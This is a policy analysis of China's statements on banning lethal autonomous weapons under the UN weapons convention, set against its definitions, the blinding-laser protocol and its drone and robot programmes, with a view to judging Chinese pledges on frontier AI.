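# China's position on autonomous weapons and how to read its pledges to limit AI

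## The weapons talks and the question they raise about AI pledges

On 13 April 2018, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, China's delegation called for a new international agreement against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which find and attack targets with no person involved. When campaigners at the meeting asked how far the ban would go, the delegation said it covered using such weapons but not developing or producing them. Wareham (2018) recorded both statements in *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups. Human Rights Watch (2018), a coalition member, welcomed China's support the same day and noted that the call was "limited to use only".

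Even with that limit, China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council asking for a ban. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiations on new law that week. The campaign added China to its list of supporters, which then had 26 states, and put an asterisk beside its name.

### The treaty and its habit of consensus

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The treaty itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in attached protocols, each on one kind of weapon. China was proposing a sixth protocol. The existing five, as listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

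Any party to the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General passes the proposal to the other parties, and if a majority of them (at least eighteen) want a conference, he must call one and invite every state. If the conference agrees on a text, the protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. A country that joins the Convention must accept at least two protocols but can decline the rest, and it can later withdraw from any of them on a year's notice, unless it is then at war. A state could therefore propose a ban, see it adopted and still not be bound by it.

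The parties work by consensus, although those articles don't mention it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, a bulletin from a disarmament group that follows the talks, explains that the parties treat consensus as unanimity, which gives each of them a veto, even over procedure. In 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots, Russia objected to basic procedural decisions for two days, until the chair gave up on a formal meeting and held an informal one without recording or live streaming. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that in November 2026 the parties struck the word "negotiate" from their final text because Russia would not accept it.

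All three accounts come from people who want a treaty and blame the procedure for the lack of one. However, Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *AI in the Military Domain*, points out that many states see consensus as vital to protecting their national security, and that major military powers want to keep the subject in the CCW for this reason. A majority could outvote them in the UN General Assembly. A ban also does little if the countries able to build the weapon don't join it. When other governments lost patience with the CCW over landmines and cluster munitions, they wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, but China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

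Because the Geneva talks customarily decide by consensus, a state can back a proposal there with little prospect of having to live under it, so long as some other state is sure to object. In April 2018 five states had objected openly, so no one has yet tested China's offer. This does not show that China was insincere, since a sincere supporter would have met the same objections.

### The expert group

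Parties to the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the group ten days of meetings for the following year. Despite its name, the group is mostly a diplomatic forum. Its meetings are open to any interested state, UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered campaign groups. It cannot make law, and it reports to the CCW's parties, who decide what to do next.

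The group has made slow progress. It adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes two matters as settled: international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The chapter also reports growing support for a "two-tiered" scheme, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and restrict the others. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier.

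For 2024 to 2026, the parties gave the group a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, produced a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each reading. By September 2025, 42 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of that draft, while others replied that existing law was enough.

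### What the weapons are, and what human control means

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to the provisional definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which warns that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

A garden sprinkler that uses a camera to keep cats off flower beds works the same way. The owner switches it on and goes to work. When software detects the shape of a cat in the camera's pictures, it opens the valve. The owner chose the kind of target, the place and the hours, but not the particular cat or the moment it is sprayed, and the sprinkler will sometimes mistake a small dog for a cat. Similarly, a military drone can fly over a stretch of road, look for anything shaped like a tank, and dive at what it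 finds. With a guided missile that a soldier launches at a tank he has picked out on a screen, the soldier selects the target.

The group spends much of its time debating the limits of this definition. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only systems that perform all three functions, and warn that without the word "identify" it would also cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word could only narrow the definition. States also disagree about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping it because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most states would drop it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word could exempt systems that only injure people or damage property. Bruun and colleagues trace these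 arguments to the states' own interests in how broad the group's work should be. That seems right, because a government that cannot stop a ban can still use the definition to narrow it.

Human control is the requirement that people can direct, supervise or stop a system. The owner of the sprinkler might approve each spray from a phone, sit at the window with a hand on the tap, or only set the timer. These are all forms of control, and states disagree about how much is enough. Some argue that the law of war demands "meaningful human control", which implies a person constantly making analytical decisions. Others say the amount depends on the setting, and that a system firing at incoming missiles over open sea needs less supervision than one searching for fighters in a town. The chair's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", won wide support in 2025 but left open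 whether the law requires such control. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that existing law already does. The United States considers it good guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal duty in itself.

Nearly every government that speaks in Geneva endorses human control in some form, as Wareham already found in 2018, so the endorsement alone is weak evidence of what a government would give up.

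### What a weapons rule can forbid

A rule against a weapon can prohibit states from developing, possessing, transferring or using it. Many treaties cover several of these activities, but the prohibitions differ in what a government gives up by accepting them and in how easily others can detect violations.

A ban on use is the least restrictive kind of weapons ban. The CCW's first protocol, for example, forbids only the use of weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body. A state bound by such a rule can keep its laboratories, factories and stocks, so it gives up nothing in peacetime. Because it still has the weapons, it can break the rule on the first day of a war, and other states have no breach to look for until then.

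The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers forbids transfer as well as use. A ban on transfer costs exporters some sales, and violations can leave traces, since a sale has a buyer, a shipment and usually a contract. The protocol is also the favourite precedent of those who want early rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use spreads, and in 2016 the CCW's parties noted that there had been no confirmed use of such lasers. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their other lasers, and they may not have wanted the forbidden kind very much. The CCW also sends no inspectors and relies on states' reports about themselves, and in 2016 the parties were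 still asking their chair to encourage more states to file them.

A pledge to give up a weapon demands more of a state that already has it. The 1997 landmine treaty requires its members to destroy their stockpiles of anti-personnel mines within four years of joining, so they lose something they have paid for and may have planned to rely on. Outsiders can at least check compliance, because mines are physical objects whose destruction they can watch.

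The most demanding rule forbids a state to develop the weapon at all, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does. A government that keeps such a rule has no weapon to use when a war goes badly. But research is easy to hide, so a ban without a way to check compliance may restrain only the governments that intended to comply. The convention has no inspectorate. After joining it, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

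Autonomy makes checking harder at all four points, because the forbidden feature is largely software. A drone that a pilot steers and a drone that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, sensors and warhead. An inspector counting drones in a hangar could not tell which kind they were, and a state could convert one kind into the other with a software update. Even on the battlefield, wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike. A ban on use therefore loses part of the advantage it has with most weapons, which is that breaches happen in the open.

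Campaigners wanted much more than China offered. Four days before China's announcement, Human Rights Watch (2018) told the same meeting that a requirement of meaningful human control and a prohibition on development, production and use were "two sides of the same coin". China offered a ban on use alone, which falls short of that demand but looks fairly normal by the standards of the CCW. The Convention's full title refers only to restricting use, and its preamble only expresses a hope that other disarmament talks will lead to an end to production and stockpiling. The limit China announced in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of bad faith on its own. Which weapons the ban would cover is more telling, and China's later papers define them narrowly.

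### From weapons to frontier AI

China's statement of April 2018 is an example of a restraint pledge, which is a public statement by a government that it will not do, or would agree not to do, something it could do. A government that says it will not build a weapon accepts a limit immediately, but one that says it would agree not to use a weapon accepts no limit until the others sign. China's statement was of the second kind, since it expressed a desire to negotiate and conclude a protocol. The term covers only governments. Calls for limits by Chinese scientists or law professors may indicate how official thinking will develop, but they do not commit the Chinese government.

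Chinese officials also speak about limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Other governments have to decide how much to rely on such statements, and they have few past cases to learn from. Autonomous weapons are one of the longest-running cases. The technology has military value, and China has had a public position on it since 2018, which can be compared with years of conduct. If the weapons pledge follows a pattern, what can other governments infer from it about Chinese statements on limiting frontier AI?

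The answer depends on which of at least three readings of the pattern is right. One is that China designed the pledge so that it would give up nothing. CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), published five days after the announcement, already raised this suspicion, judging that the pledge was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons itself. Another is that the offer is sincere but conditional, and China would accept real limits if its rivals accepted the same ones. The third is that China is acting as any major military power does, supporting the rules that leave its own forces free and resisting the rest.

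## What China proposed to ban and what its definition leaves out

China's position is usually summarized as support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its delegation told campaigners this in April 2018. China's other papers fit the summary less well. The summary also omits what China counts as a fully autonomous weapon, which is the detail that matters most for choosing between the three readings.

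### Nine years of changing wording

China supported a binding rule sixteen months before the Geneva announcement. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) backed "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" and named the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as the model. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, thought they could not judge whether harm to civilians was proportionate to a military gain, and expected trouble in holding anyone accountable for what they did. It objected that states' own legal reviews of new weapons differ from state to state and have no binding force. It also warned that the development and use of LAWS would make wars cheaper and more frequent, but the protocol it wanted dealt with use, not development.

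China's 2016 paper did not define autonomous weapons. China said countries had to agree on a definition before discussing anything else, and it rejected "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners preferred, as too vague to describe what people should do. In its 2021 and 2022 papers, China asked only for "human control", although *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, presents meaningful human control as China's consistent position in Geneva.

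In April 2018 China dropped its support for a protocol and then restored it within days. Its position paper for that month's meeting did not ask for one, as the defence analyst Elsa Kania noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which compares the paper with China's 2016 text. China instead recommended "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" and opposed any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". On the last day of the meeting, its delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol, and this time it spoke of a ban. The delegation may have received new instructions late, or China may have wanted to keep the larger offer out of the written paper.

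The April paper supplied the definition missing in 2016, listing five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. This list is the best available guide to what the delegation's proposed ban on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems" would have covered.

In December 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs addressed military AI as a whole in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted the disarmament ambassador Li Song, who called the paper China's first proposal on the subject and said it covered research and development, deployment and use. The ministry asked countries for "self-restraint" in AI research and development. It wanted weapons to stay under human control and countries to make efforts to ensure that people could suspend them at any time. Many ordinary missiles could not meet that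 last request if it were taken literally, because nobody can call them back after launch, but the ministry asked only for efforts. It also accepted that countries would go on "developing advanced weapon systems". The paper contains no ban and does not mention LAWS. It covered far more weapons than the 2018 offer and touched on development, but it proposed nothing binding.

China proposed a ban again in the summer of 2022, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the fullest statement of its position so far. It divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and proposed that states prohibit the first group and regulate the second. China no longer limited the prohibition to use, and wrote that states could work towards a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". The short version of China's position therefore appears to have been out of date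 since then.

China also wrote that countries "need to enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", a phrase almost unchanged from 2021. The short version leaves that out too. But the request appears in the passage about acceptable weapons, where countries are to "decide on their own specific measures", so China was asking for voluntary moderation, far short of a development ban. Its wording on the prohibition had also weakened. In 2018 the delegation expressed a desire to negotiate and conclude a protocol, while in 2022 China wrote that the international community "could consider" working on one.

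Since then, China's statements have gradually dropped the ban and made support for a binding instrument conditional. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) called such an instrument necessary "when conditions are ripe". The ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) changed the wording to "when the conditions are mature" and added that states should first agree on "working characterisations" and on the scope of regulation. The delegation did not explain in either year who would judge whether the conditions had been met. In a body that works by consensus, any state, including China, can prevent them from being met by disputing the definition.

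China had already put the definition first in 2016, so the condition is less of a retreat than it looks. But China no longer describes what the "legally binding instrument" would contain. It might ban use, ban development, or only set rules about testing and training.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW's annual meeting that November, mentions neither a binding instrument nor the five characteristics. These omissions are weak evidence that China changed its position, because much of the paper is about clearing landmines, and the Lieber Institute article found that China kept the same five characteristics through the expert group's 2025 sessions.

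### Five characteristics, all of them required

China gave the basic characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon in 2022 as follows:

- Lethality: the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control" from the start of the weapon's task to its end.
- Impossibility for termination: once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
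- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: by interacting with its environment it learns on its own and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The prohibition is for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A weapon that has four of them is outside it.

China introduced the list with "include but not limited to", which may well narrow the ban, even though it sounds as though it could extend the ban to more weapons. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding a sixth could only shrink the banned class. A more generous reading is that China described one clear case and left others open, since it wrote that weapons with all five characteristics "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks but never wrote that only those weapons do. A negotiator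 who wanted to ban a weapon with four characteristics could therefore find some room in the wording. But China had warned a few paragraphs earlier that general prohibitions may undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities", and so far it has proposed banning only weapons with all five.

China's list of five characteristics hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, but its role did. In 2018 the list defined LAWS, so a weapon lacking any one of the characteristics was not a LAWS and fell outside the talks. In 2022 it defined only the unacceptable weapons, and China left the general definition of LAWS for further discussion. Weapons that lack one of the five characteristics could now at least face regulation, even if each country writes its own rules.

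However, some weapons fit neither category. An acceptable weapon, in China's description, is always under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and complies with humanitarian law. A missile that picks its own target after launch and that nobody can recall is not acceptable, because people cannot suspend it. But it is not unacceptable either, unless it also kills regardless of target and learns beyond what people expect. China did not explain what should happen to such a weapon. States could ban every weapon that is not acceptable, which would be a very wide ban, or only those that are unacceptable, which would be a very narrow one. The narrow ban is closer to what China wrote, since it tied the legal prohibition to the five characteristics.

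Two of the characteristics are also hard to apply. Whether a weapon meets the autonomy criterion depends on when its "task" begins. If the task begins with the order to attack, an officer who chooses the area has already intervened, so almost no weapon would qualify, whereas many would if it begins at launch. The evolution criterion is hard to apply because engineers who build a machine to learn presumably expect it to learn, and it is unclear how far the machine would have to exceed their expectations. China seems to have noticed the problem, since it encouraged states to work out "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

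### Four weapons put to the test

States have used weapons with some autonomous functions for decades. UNODA's *What are LAWS?* describes defensive systems, including mines, as the most common type. The table applies China's test to three kinds of weapon that armed forces have or are building, and to one imaginary kind. It uses the broader meaning of autonomy, in which the task begins at launch.

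| Weapon | Lethal | No human involvement | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-seeking loitering munition without a recall link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone swarm with an abort link and fixed software | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | No |
| Ship's automatic defence gun | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
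| Imagined weapon built to meet the list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target. This one homes in on the signals of enemy radars and dives at the source. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal, then take no further part in the attack. It attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target, although it may do terrible harm if the radar is beside a hospital, and using it there could well be unlawful. It also does not learn.

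The swarm falls outside the ban more easily, because a working abort link is enough to exempt it, even if its drones divide up a town among themselves and choose whom to attack without anyone's approval. Kania observed that a failsafe for shutting a system down would exempt it from the 2018 list. China has not addressed what happens when the enemy jams the link.

Excluding the ship's gun is less troubling. It tracks and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, while the crew watches and can switch it off. Many governments that want strict rules would still allow such guns, and a definition that covered them would have little chance of being adopted in Geneva.

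Among weapons already in wide use, the old-fashioned anti-personnel mine probably comes closest to China's list. It is lethal, it works without human involvement once buried, the simpler kinds cannot be switched off, and it harms civilians and soldiers alike. It falls outside the list only because it cannot learn, and so lacks the last characteristic, evolution. China would call a mine automatic rather than autonomous, and in 2022 it asked the expert group to distinguish between the two. Still, it is odd for a ban on machines that kill without human control to depend on whether the machine can learn. The ban would also not cover a weapon with fixed software that hunted people through a city, could not be recalled and did not distinguish between civilians and soldiers.

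Humanitarian law already rules out the imagined weapon in almost any setting where civilians might be present. The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, forbids attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A weapon that kills regardless of conditions and targets clearly fits that description. A new protocol would therefore make few lawful attacks unlawful, though it would name the prohibition and perhaps ban sales. It might also help to bind states outside the 1977 protocol, such as the United States, although customary law already requires them to distinguish between military and civilian targets.

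It is also hard to see what use an army would have for such a weapon. A commander could not aim it, recall it or predict what it would be doing a week later, and it could attack his own troops. Kania thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use one, because its command culture prizes central control and is reluctant to give even its own officers much freedom. These are strong reasons to doubt that an army would want such a weapon, but they do not prove that none would. The Soviet Union made weapons from several contagious diseases, which also kill indiscriminately, evolve and cannot be recalled. A government might want a similar weapon for revenge, or to make abandoned ground deadly.

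Chinese delegates do not accept that the definition is narrow. In an interview study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they argued that rapid progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight. They may be right, but the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, and such weapons would be certain to have only one.

### What the blinding-laser protocol forbids

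China named the protocol on blinding lasers as its model in 2016 and again in 2022, so the protocol's text is the best evidence of what China means by prohibiting a weapon.

Article 1 forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to any state or non-state recipient. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training their soldiers, to avoid blinding people with other battlefield lasers, such as rangefinders. Under Article 3, blinding someone is not a violation if it is an incidental effect of using a laser legitimately, including against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight that is seriously disabling. The threshold is vision worse than 20/200, which means seeing less detail at 20 feet than a healthy eye sees at 200.

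No article forbids a state to develop, manufacture or stockpile the lasers. If China meant what it wrote about following this example, its 2022 proposal is most naturally read as a ban on use and transfer. That would add a ban on exports to the "use only" position of 2018, but a state could still build and stockpile the weapon. The change of wording in 2022 therefore matters less than it first appears, although the paper would not prevent negotiators from going further than this example.

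The negotiators deliberately left out production. Doswald-Beck, who followed the 1995 negotiations as a lawyer for the ICRC, describes them in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). An early draft had the words "produce and" in square brackets before "employ", which showed that states disagreed about them. Ten states wanted to forbid production. Four spoke against it, arguing that a ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The chairman also thought that a production ban would need intrusive inspections, and the words were dropped. The parties then declared that they recognised a need for "total prohibition" and might return to production at a later conference.

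China's part in those talks was constructive, by Doswald-Beck's account. It arrived without a position, except to suggest that landmines should have priority, and then said it was ready to negotiate. When Germany proposed banning only orders to blind people, China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded someone on his own initiative. In the closing session, China urged all states to ratify the protocol. It is now a party itself.

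China also stood to lose arms sales. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, the company promised that the device would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. A year later Doswald-Beck found indications that Norinco had taken it off the market. The United States stopped its rifle-mounted laser at about the time the protocol was agreed. These two cases suggest that a ban on use and transfer can end production even if it doesn't cover production, presumably because armies lose interest in buying weapons they aren't allowed to use. But Doswald-Beck was writing within a year of the agreement, and the ICRC had campaigned for it, so the evidence for a lasting effect is thin.

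China's proposal defines the banned weapon differently from its model, the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Delegates negotiating that protocol argued at length about the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC pressed for a clearer text, and the final version covers lasers that have blinding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving a laser a second function. China's five-part test covers only weapons that cannot be switched off, so a manufacturer could avoid its ban by adding an off switch.

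Armies also had more reason to want blinding lasers than the weapons China proposed to ban. The lasers could be aimed at one soldier among many, they did not kill, and experts whom the ICRC consulted disagreed about whether using them to blind was already illegal. At least two countries were about to sell or buy them when they were prohibited. A weapon with all five of China's characteristics is already unlawful in most conceivable uses, and no one is known to be selling one. To restrict armies comparably to the laser protocol, a ban would have to cover weapons that can be aimed and that commanders want, such as loitering munitions or swarms.

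### How the expert group defines the weapon

The expert group's working definition is much wider, covering any system that can identify, select and engage a target on its own. Under the December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS rolling text, a system meets the definition even if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if the system might be used only to injure people or destroy objects. The definition would cover both the loitering munition and the swarm. It would also cover the ship's gun when it runs automatically, unless states used a clause that lets them exclude certain types later.

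This definition includes rough counterparts to two of China's five characteristics, lethality and autonomy. The other three appear later in the draft as separate faults that states must avoid or correct. The draft prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate. Under the draft, states should also be able to deactivate a LAWS in time or else fit it with a mechanism such as self-destruction, and should ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission through real-time machine learning. A weapon with just one of these faults would fail to meet the draft's requirements, but China's ban would cover it only if it had all three and was also lethal and fully autonomous.

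The draft defines LAWS widely but bans only some of them. It prohibits the use of LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Much of this restates duties that states already have, and China's proposal has the same weakness. The draft's provisions on deactivation and learning say "should", so they are recommendations. China and the draft are closer on what to ban than their definitions suggest. They differ more on how to regulate the many autonomous weapons that would remain lawful. The draft contains common standards for these weapons, while China would let each country choose its own.

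The draft also covers more than the use of LAWS. States "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law, though they may keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures. The laser protocol forbids transfer but not manufacture or stockpiling, and China's 2018 offer did not address transfer, manufacture or stockpiling.

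The Chinese military has used a definition that resembles the expert group's. Kania cited the military's 2011 dictionary of terms, which describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. Such a weapon cannot have all five characteristics, because a weapon that distinguishes enemy targets does not kill regardless of target. The dictionary entry is old and is not a legal position, but it shows that a broader and more practical description was available in Chinese when the diplomats wrote their list.

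The text has changed since December 2025. UNODA lists a version from June 2026 and a final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's presentation in a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a text by 128 countries defining the weapons. The agreement is looser than that description suggests, because Turkey told the closing session, in another United Nations transcript, that it understood the characterization as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

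The rules around the definition also became weaker. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch based on *Washington Post* reporting, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted on the last day. These included requirements that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, and that a person review AI-identified targets before a strike. In November the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and Løvold reported that the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had dropped out of the text overnight.

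China's condition has been partly met. In October 2025 it asked for consensus on working characterizations and on scope before negotiations could begin. Eleven months later the group adopted a characterization, and since it decides by consensus, China did not block it. The scope of any future rules is still open. If the missing definition held China back, its next statements should describe the conditions as closer to mature than they were in 2025. If China repeats the old formula unchanged, or again makes agreement conditional on the five characteristics, it will be harder to believe that the definition was the obstacle.

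## The view that the pledge was built to cost nothing

Some analysts think China's pledge gave up nothing China would miss. Elsa Kania argued this first, in a 2018 commentary for the website *Lawfare*. She found in China's papers "a degree of strategic ambiguity and apparent preference for optionality". She thought the vague wording might let China side with the states that wanted a ban while keeping the freedom to build autonomous weapons. Eight years later, Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, came to much the same view, writing for the Lieber Institute that China's stance is "an undeniably comfortable one with little risk".

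Neither of them lists the steps of the argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. China would ban only weapons with all five of its characteristics, and almost no weapon that an army would want has all five.
2. China's armed forces go on developing autonomous weapons that lack at least one of them.
3. China gains in reputation by supporting a ban.
4. A government that would never accept a real limit would therefore make the same pledge, so the pledge is no evidence that China would accept one.

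Mako mostly writes about the banned class and the timing. He argues that the all-five test leaves out "a wide range of emerging autonomous capabilities, many of which Beijing is developing". He also expects China to go on waiting for "ripe" conditions. China says it needs agreement on definitions before it negotiates, but its own narrow definition helps to prevent that agreement by keeping states divided. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution urging states to complete the elements of an instrument. Mako reports that 156 states supported it and China abstained. Abstaining is odd for a government that wants a treaty, although China could answer that its conditions had not been met.

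Kania paid more attention to what China might gain. She wrote that a ban on such an unusual weapon could be symbolic and could implicitly legitimize the less extreme autonomous weapons that armies do want, in which case China would benefit from the pledge. She also described the Chinese military idea of legal warfare, which means using law to discredit an opponent and restrict what it can do. China might hope to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more exposed to public opinion. As a precedent, she cited cyberspace, where China repeatedly denounced American "hegemonism" while building its own offensive forces.

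The claim about reputation has the least evidence. Kania offered it only as a possibility, and campaigners pointed out the limits of China's offer on the day it was made. But if the pledge required China to give up nothing, even a small gain in reputation would be reason enough to make it.

### What China has been building

On the day of the 2018 announcement, China's air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania thought the two announcements together showed that the pledge was unlikely to stop China from building such weapons, and her forecast has held up well. But the timing doesn't show that anyone coordinated the announcements, and she herself warned that China's diplomats and soldiers may not think alike.

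Outsiders know the newer weapons mainly from Chinese state television, manufacturers' publicity and military tenders. Manufacturers want sales, the government wants to deter its rivals, and many of the American researchers who collect the material want Washington to respond to it, so all of them have some reason to exaggerate how intelligent the weapons are.

Drone swarms are the most prominent part of the programme. On 20 January 2026 state television reported on a test by the National University of Defense Technology, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to the broadcast, one soldier could control more than 200 drones while algorithms assigned tasks and switched drones between scouting, diversion and strikes. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch*, thought it more significant that drone warfare had become a regular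 part of the PLA's annual training.

Two months later the state-owned electronics group CETC demonstrated a swarm system called Atlas. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), a second article by Mako, describes one operator directing up to 96 fixed-wing drones, with software that supposedly lets them tell targets apart and divide up the work. In a broadcast quoted in Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the engineers also claimed that the drones could complete their mission together "even with zero signal". The footage shows a vehicle launching drones, but their ability to choose between targets or carry on without contact is the maker's claim.

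If the claim about lost signals is true, a jammed Atlas swarm might have three of China's five characteristics. It would be lethal, act without people and be impossible to recall, because drones out of contact cannot get approval or receive an order to stop. It would still fall outside the ban as long as it could tell targets apart and did not learn beyond what its makers expected.

The numbers matter even without the claims, because nobody can study 96 targets one by one during a fast attack. The operator of a large swarm will probably approve a mission and leave many of the details to software. PLA writers want large swarms. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) analysed a March 2026 article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, that argued for winning by numbers.

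CETC's own research institute is more cautious than the television reports. In September 2026 it wrote that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment", but warned that hundreds of drones in the air may look impressive without being effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) in the state-owned *Global Times*.

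Another state-owned company has worked on the software that directs such groups. It showed the first version of its Hongshan system, with coordinated swarm flights, at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) describes a new version for the show that opens on 7 December 2026. The new version is supposed to link drones, ground vehicles and boats, and to generate strike plans with AI. The company plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base 2,600 kilometres away, so people at a control centre would still give orders. A Chinese military commentator added that the machines at the far end need to make some decisions themselves because satellite links are slow.

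China's uncrewed combat aircraft are easier to confirm than their autonomy. At the parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the armed forces displayed two large new models and at least two "loyal wingmen", uncrewed jets meant to accompany a piloted fighter, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. That November the air force showed a GJ-11 stealth drone flying in formation with a piloted J-20, as Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026 as UAE seeks* (2026) records. Mako writes that the GJ-11 has reached operational testing and that its makers want it to navigate, jam and strike with a high degree of autonomy. Formation flight is evidence of good flight control, but it doesn't show whether a person or a computer would pick the target.

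Ground robots already appear in exercises. In *China's War Wolves*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026) collected footage of four-legged robots with rifles moving ahead of infantry through mock towns. Other robots carry ammunition or explosives. According to Chinese reports, the robots find their own way, identify targets, and can track a target and be "ready" to engage it within about 150 metres of an enemy position. It is unclear from that wording whether a soldier or the robot decides to fire. Footage can't resolve the question, because a robot that shoots on a soldier's radio command looks the same as one that shoots by itself.

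Singleton and colleagues sum up current PLA thinking as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", in which commanders set goals and limits and machines do the rest. Such weapons would fall well outside China's ban. However, the title of the Chinese article they cite for the phrase suggests that it is about foreign militaries, so it may not describe Chinese plans. They also observe that there is less discussion in open PLA writing of how people would keep reliable control over fast machines when communications are poor.

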